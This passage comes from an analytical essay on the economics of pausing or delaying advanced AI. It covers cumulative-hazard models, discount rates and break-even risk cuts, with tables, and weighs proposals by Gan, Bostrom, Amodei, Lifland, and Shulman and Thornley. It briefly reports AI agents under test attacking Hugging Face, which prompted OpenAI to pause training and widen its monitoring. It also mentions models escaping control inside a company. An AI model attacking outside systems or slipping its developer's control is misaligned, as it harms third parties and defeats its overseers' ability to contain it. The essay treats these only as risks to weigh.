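The models so far treat a delay as time when the new AI does no harm. But a developer that pauses may keep its existing systems running, and those could be dangerous too. Gan separates the hazard of operating the current model from the hazard of advancing to a stronger one, and a pause stops only the hazard of advancing.

His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The value of pausing for another month is

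m × A − w

where m is the monthly rate at which safety work lowers later hazards, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from the model already running. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002. A month's pause therefore saves about 0.117 of cumulative hazard, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

As development continues, w rises and A shrinks, so a month's pause has negative value if it starts after month 15.9 of the 18. By the end, the running model alone adds hazard at a rate of about 0.6 a month, and little danger remains ahead for new safety knowledge to reduce. If the lab moves its computing power for capability research into safety work during the pause, a month's pause at the start saves 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If the lab gives all its computing power to customers instead,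 pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

Gan takes the length of the scenario and the chance of catastrophe from one group's judgments, those of the AI Futures Project. The 40 percent chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause is also an assumption, because he set the productivity of safety research to match the group's figure for a strict safety regime. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of only 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and safety work just as productive, a one-month pause at the start would save about 0.009 instead of 0.117. The value of pausing for a month would still turn negative at month 15.9, because the benefit and cost would shrink in proportion.

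The finding that earlier months are worth more also depends on how safety research works. It seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly and pause there, but Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive over the scenario and that half of what researchers learn at the start is obsolete by the end, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. With only the productivity increase, pausing at once is still best.

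If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can raise the chance of catastrophe, because people live longer with each dangerous model. One of Gan's rules limits the lab's research computing power enough to extend the 18 months to 30. When safety research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

However, a full 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even then. The lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. This benefit assumes that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed (a ζ of 1). If catching up quickly is disproportionately dangerous, the pause could raise the risk.

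The case for delaying a release depends largely on whether the delay removes exposure to the system. Keeping a model from the public prevents public misuse, but the model could still escape control inside the company. A developer that could shut down its dangerous models during a pause would bring w close to zero, and even a late pause would then be worthwhile if safety work achieved anything. But safety researchers may need those models for their work.

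### If death rates change before launch

Earlier AI systems may also change how many people die during the wait. Bostrom considers what happens if the yearly death rate jumps from 2.5 to 5 percent as soon as superintelligence is ready to launch, or falls to 0.07 percent, the rate he otherwise expects only after a successful launch. The table gives the best pauses in the scenario described earlier, where the system already exists and safety work is fastest at first:

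| Risk when the system first exists | Death rate stays at 2.5%, ρ of 3% | Rises to 5%, ρ of 3% | Falls to 0.07%, ρ of 3% | Falls to 0.07%, ρ of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 1.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

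Doubling the death rate shortens some pauses and leaves others unchanged. A large fall in the death rate lengthens most pauses, especially at the lower discount rate. When few people die during a pause, impatience for a better life is nearly the only reason to hurry, so halving the discount rate ρ almost halves the yearly loss from waiting. At today's death rate, halving ρ would reduce that loss by a smaller proportion, because deaths account for much of it.

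Even if people stopped dying, launching fairly soon could be best, provided that life afterwards would be much better, people were somewhat impatient and safety work kept making progress. If people were not impatient and nobody died, they would have no reason in this model to accept any risk that further work could remove.

Bostrom thinks that if the death rate changed suddenly around this time, it would more likely rise than fall. Nearly finished systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the stakes enough to start a major war, while new medicines need trials and time to reach most of the world. That is a reason to keep pauses short once such systems exist, but also to control access to them during a pause, since the higher death rate would come partly from how people use them.

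The prospect of better medicine can justify delaying superintelligence even before that medicine arrives. Suppose people become confident that the death rate will fall by 90 percent in five years without superintelligence. If they waited 50 years, they would face five years at today's death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, which carries the same total risk of death as 9.5 years at today's rate. A medical AI system that people could safely release on its own would therefore make delaying a more dangerous system less harmful.

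## One release decision under different discounting rules

An invented case allows a direct comparison of these choices. A developer has a system that would permanently raise everyone's consumption by 10 percent. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, which is Jones's figure for an average American. Releasing the system today carries a 0.5 percent chance of extinction, and a successful release leaves the background hazard unchanged. The first calculation uses logarithmic utility and no other growth in consumption.

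### What a year's delay must achieve

Without a release, each person's well-being is worth 6 a year, measured in years of today's consumption. Ten percent more consumption adds the natural logarithm of 1.1, or 0.095, which raises it to 6.095. Never releasing is then worth 6/(ρ+λ), and releasing now is worth (1 − p) × 6.095/(ρ+λ). The discount rate cancels, so releasing now is better than never releasing if

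p < 1 − 6/6.095 = 1.6 percent

A risk of 0.5 percent passes this test at any discount rate, but whether to release today or in a year is a separate question. Counting in whole years, a one-year delay gives up an expected gain of 0.995 × 6.095 − 6, or 0.065 years of consumption per person. In exchange, a lower risk protects all later years, which are together worth 6.095/(ρ+λ). The break-even risk reduction is the first number divided by the second. The last column shows the best delay if safety work lowers the risk at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year.

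| ρ+λ | Rule it stands for | Value of the future, in years of consumption | Break-even cut, in percentage points | As a share of the 0.5% risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stern's extinction hazard, with no other time preference | 6,095 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 35 years |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus's ρ, or the British rate for health and life | 406 | 0.016 | 3.2% | 9 years |
| 3.5% | British standard rate | 174 | 0.037 | 7.4% | 2 years |
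| 7% | Higher American rate | 87 | 0.074 | 15% | None |
| 1% or 5%, equal chances | Weitzman's argument for declining rates | 366 | 0.018 | 3.5% | 9 years |

The British standard rate and the American rate are meant for money, but an analyst might apply them to well-being anyway. The British health rate already allows for catastrophe, so adding a background hazard to it would count that risk twice.

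The choice of discounting rule changes the decision only when a year of safety work would likely cut the risk by between 0.2 and 15 percent. Every rule in the table favors waiting if the likely cut is larger, and releasing now if it is smaller. The range is wide, and real estimates could easily fall inside it.

### Changing one assumption at a time

**Ordinary growth.** The discount rate cancels in the comparison with never releasing only because consumption is otherwise constant. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year anyway, future lives become more valuable, and extinction destroys more. The highest acceptable risk then depends on the rate:

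| ρ+λ | No other growth, η = 1 | 2% growth, η = 1 | 2% growth, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 7% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

At Stern's rate, the 0.5 percent risk is now too high, so never releasing is better than releasing today. With an η of 2, the extra 10 percent of consumption also adds less and less to welfare as people get richer, while extinction still eliminates all future welfare. The figures for 0.1 percent depend on growth continuing for many centuries, so they are less reliable than the others. But they show that a patient planner can reject a release that looks safe enough when growth is left out.

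**Lower mortality.** Suppose a release also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, with births continuing at the same rate, as in Jones's second model. With an effective discount rate of 2 percent before release, the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice rises from 1.6 to 26 percent. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by about half a percentage point, which is the entire risk, so the developer should release immediately.

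This answer hardly depends on discounting. The break-even cut stays at about half a percentage point whether the effective rate is raised to 6 percent or lowered to 0.55 percent, although the limit for a now-or-never choice moves from 10 to 91 percent. The cut barely changes because the two losses being compared happen at almost the same time. An extra 0.5 percent of people die with each year of waiting, and releasing today risks the same number of deaths in expectation. In practice, new treatments take years to reach people, which would somewhat reduce the loss from waiting.

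Counting only people now alive means replacing the extinction hazard with their death rate of 2.5 percent. With no pure time preference, the break-even cut then rises from 0.2 to 5.3 percent of the risk, and the best delay falls from 35 years to less than five. The risk limit for a now-or-never choice stays at 1.6 percent, because the release doesn't lengthen anyone's life in this version.

Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Suppose a rival will release an equally useful and completely safe system in one year. The developer's release brings only one extra year of benefits. The highest acceptable risk is then 0.02 percent at a discount rate of 1.5 percent and 0.1 percent at 7 percent. A 0.5 percent risk would be acceptable only if the rival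 were about 26 years behind at the lower rate, or nearly six at the higher one.

The answer changes if the rival's system is dangerous and a successful release today would remove that danger. The developer should then go first if the rival's risk is above roughly 0.5 percent, because it is choosing between two risks of extinction a year apart. Discounting moves this threshold only from 0.50 percent at Stern's rate to 0.43 percent at 7 percent. It is much less certain that an early release would protect anyone. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defenses against carelessly built ones. If they are not, going first only adds the developer's risk to the rival's.

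**A disaster that people recover from.** Suppose the 0.5 percent risk is of a disaster that kills half of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild and later generations are no worse off. People have 40 years left on average, which makes each life worth 240 years of consumption, so the disaster would cost 120 years per person. At Stern's rate, a delay gives up 0.095 years of consumption per person, so it has to cut the risk by at least 16 percent to be worthwhile. At a rate of 7 percent, it has to cut the risk by at least 10 percent.

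So a seventyfold increase in the discount rate makes little difference, because both the gains from release and the losses from the disaster come early. It slightly favors delay, because a planner who discounts heavily gets some benefit from postponing the disaster. This calculation values each life at a fixed price, based on what people pay for safety today. Discounting each victim's remaining years instead would give break-even cuts between 14 and 50 percent, still a much narrower range than for extinction.

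The number of deaths matters far more. If the disaster killed a tenth of humanity, then at Stern's rate a one-year delay would have to remove about four fifths of the risk to be worthwhile. Covid-19 is a useful comparison for smaller disasters. In his later paper, Jones puts its mortality rate at about 0.3 percent and the resulting loss of economic activity in the United States at nearly 4 percent of GDP. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount to give up, and in an earlier model he and two colleagues found that society would have given up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a slightly deadlier version. In the invented case, a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 would cost about 0.76 years of consumption per person, and a one-year delay to prevent it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability by about 13 percentage points.

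### Which discounting choices matter most

In the original case, the discounting choices change the break-even cut by very different amounts:

| Choice | Break-even cut, as a share of the risk | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Count only people now alive instead of all generations, with ρ = 0 | 0.2% → 5.3% | 25 |
| Raise the extinction hazard from 0.01% to 0.2%, with ρ = 0 | 0.02% → 0.4% | 20 |
| Raise ρ from 0 to 1.5%, counting all generations | 0.2% → 3.4% | 16 |
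| Use the British standard rate instead of the health rate | 3.2% → 7.4% | 2.3 |
| Use a constant 3% instead of equal chances of 1% and 5% | 3.5% → 6.4% | 1.8 |
| Raise the extinction hazard from 0.01% to 0.2%, with ρ = 1.5% | 3.2% → 3.6% | 1.1 |

The three changes with the largest effects all start from a ρ of zero. At a ρ of 1.5 percent, even a twentyfold disagreement about the extinction hazard matters little, and leaving out later generations multiplies the break-even cut by only two and a half. An analyst with no pure time preference has to be much more careful about the hazard and about whose lives to count. Using a rate meant for money is a smaller mistake here than for a death 50 years away, but it still shortens the best delay from nine years to two.

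Uncertainty about p is at least as important as any of these choices. At a rate of 1.5 percent, the break-even cut is 22 percent of the risk if p is 0.1 percent, but less than 1 percent if p is 1 percent. If p is above 1.6 percent, releasing today is worse than never releasing. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of AI's existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those estimates cover AI in general, and a single release could be far safer. But nobody can currently measure p precisely enough to tell 0.5 percent from 2 percent.

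Whether a delay achieves the break-even cut in risk depends on how fast safety research progresses. If a year's work lowers the risk by 1 percent, waiting is worthwhile only at discount rates below about 0.5 percent. If it lowers the risk by 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile at rates up to 4.7 percent, and if it halves the risk, at rates up to 23 percent. Gan's scenario is more optimistic than any of these. A lab that may finish at most 12 months late first puts all its computing power into safety research, and later whatever it can spare. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent even if safety research is only just productive enough for his plan to meet its limits on danger and delay, but actual safety work could achieve much less.

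Curvature has little effect in the original case. Raising η from 1 to 3 lowers the now-or-never limit only from 1.6 to 1.4 percent, because an extra 10 percent of consumption is too small for diminishing returns to matter much. In Jones's models, curvature is one of the most important inputs because consumption can rise many times over. It also becomes important here once ordinary growth is included.

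### Two weeks, a year or two, and many years

Recent delays and proposals vary widely in length. In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards desired behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to secure its research environments and monitor its models more widely. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28.

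Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for more time. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. The table shows how much of the 0.5 percent risk delays of different lengths would have to remove in the invented case:

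| Delay | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 1.5% | Rate of 3.5% | Rate of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| One year | 0.2% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 15% |
| Two years | 0.4% | 6.4% | 15% | 31% |
| Ten years | 2% | 34% | 87% | No cut is enough |

The discount rate hardly matters for a two-week pause. Judged only by its length, the pause was justified if better isolation and monitoring cut the risk by more than 0.6 percent of its size, which seems a low threshold. Because the pause was in training, it may have delayed the release by less than two weeks, which would lower the threshold further. But this calculation leaves out the computing power that the new safeguards continue to use. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

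Amodei doesn't quantify how much a year or two would help. If two years halved the risk, the delay would be worthwhile at any discount rate below 11 percent, which covers every rule considered here. But he proposes slowing down the whole industry rather than postponing one finished system, so people would still face whatever danger existing models pose in the meantime.

He also opposes a pause in AI development, which his November essay called infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed laws that would include limits on speed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland wants an early pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate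 an international slowdown.

They disagree mostly about how fast safety work proceeds and what China would do. Discounting becomes important if Lifland is right about the time needed. To be justified, a ten-year delay has to remove 2 percent of the risk at Stern's rate and 87 percent at the British standard rate. At a 7 percent discount rate, even removing all of the risk would not justify it. Someone who supports a delay that long has to defend a low discount rate, a higher estimate of p, or both.

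### How much caution official rates already support

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments don't need an unusually low discount rate to take catastrophes seriously. They assess a ten-year program against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, using methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They expect the program to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

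Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, which is below nine billion. If Americans faced the same risk as everyone else, the program would save about 181,500 of the country's 330 million people in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the entire cost immediately and that all the benefits arrive ten years later. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the benefits are still worth $646 billion today, well above the cost.

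With their preferred inputs, the benefits rise to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from assuming that the program cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1. Using the department's main value of a life, $11.8 million, raises the benefits by about another 70 percent, and lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 percent adds less than 50 percent. They calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, so the program's benefits would exceed its cost even if later generations counted for nothing.

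The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley argue that the program would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that look like ours, as far as anyone can tell. That is plausible but hard to check. Most of the money would go toward preventing pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At their most cautious values, spending that much on AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 points.

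A delay can cost far more than $10 billion. American consumption is about $56,000 a person, so in the invented case a one-year delay would cost Americans about $1.8 trillion. If the danger is a catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Thornley describe, with immediate deaths and a life valued at $7 million, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.14 percentage points to be worth its cost. If the deaths would come ten years later, it would have to lower the probability by 0.28 points at a 7 percent discount rate, or by 0.12 points at a 3 percent rate with the higher value of a life. Standard methods would therefore support a year's delay if it removed between a quarter and three fifths of the 0.5 percent risk, even if only American lives counted. A two-week delay would need to remove only about 1 or 2 percent of that risk.

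Shulman and Thornley also argue against basing government policy on the view that losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Such a policy could lead governments to pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or to regulate so cautiously that people alive today miss out on cures. They think voters would reject these sacrifices, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

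That last claim may hold for spending, where the cheapest measures probably do most of the good, but it doesn't hold for the timing of the release in the invented case. With 10 percent safety progress and no pure time preference, someone who counts only people now alive would release when the risk fell to 0.31 percent. Someone who counts all generations and uses Stern's hazard rate would wait until it fell below 0.02 percent. Standard methods justify a good deal of caution here, but they leave most of the original risk in place.

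### What an analyst should report

A single recommended release date hides most of these assumptions. A more useful report would give the break-even risk reduction for several lengths of delay, in percentage points and as a share of the current risk. Safety researchers could then judge whether their planned work is likely to achieve that reduction, even if they disagree with the analyst about ρ. The report should also specify the background hazard and whether it measures individual deaths or human extinction, and confirm that the discount rate doesn't already include it. Leaving out later generations is a moral choice, so the report should show the result with and without them.

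Finally, the analyst should list the changes that would reverse the answer. Suppose that in the original case the discount rate is 1.5 percent and a year of safety work would lower the risk by 5 percent, from 0.5 to 0.475 percent. Waiting a year is then better than releasing now. Any one of the following changes would reverse that:

| Assumption | Original value | Release now if |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate, including the hazard | 1.5% | It is above 2.4% |
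| Risk at release today | 0.5% | It is below 0.36% |
| Cut in risk from a year's work | 5% of the risk | It is below 3.2% |
| Whose lives count | All generations | Only people now alive count, which adds their 2.5% death rate |
| Effect of release on the death rate | None | It prevents more than about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year |
| A rival's release | None | It would come in a year with a risk above 0.48%, and releasing first would remove that danger |

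The threshold for the death rate is low. Road accidents kill about 41,000 Americans a year, or 12 in every 100,000. If the whole world had that rate, a system that prevented a little over three quarters of road deaths would be worth releasing immediately. An analyst who considers extinction worse than the same expected number of separate deaths would need the system to save more lives to justify immediate release, and should report how many more.
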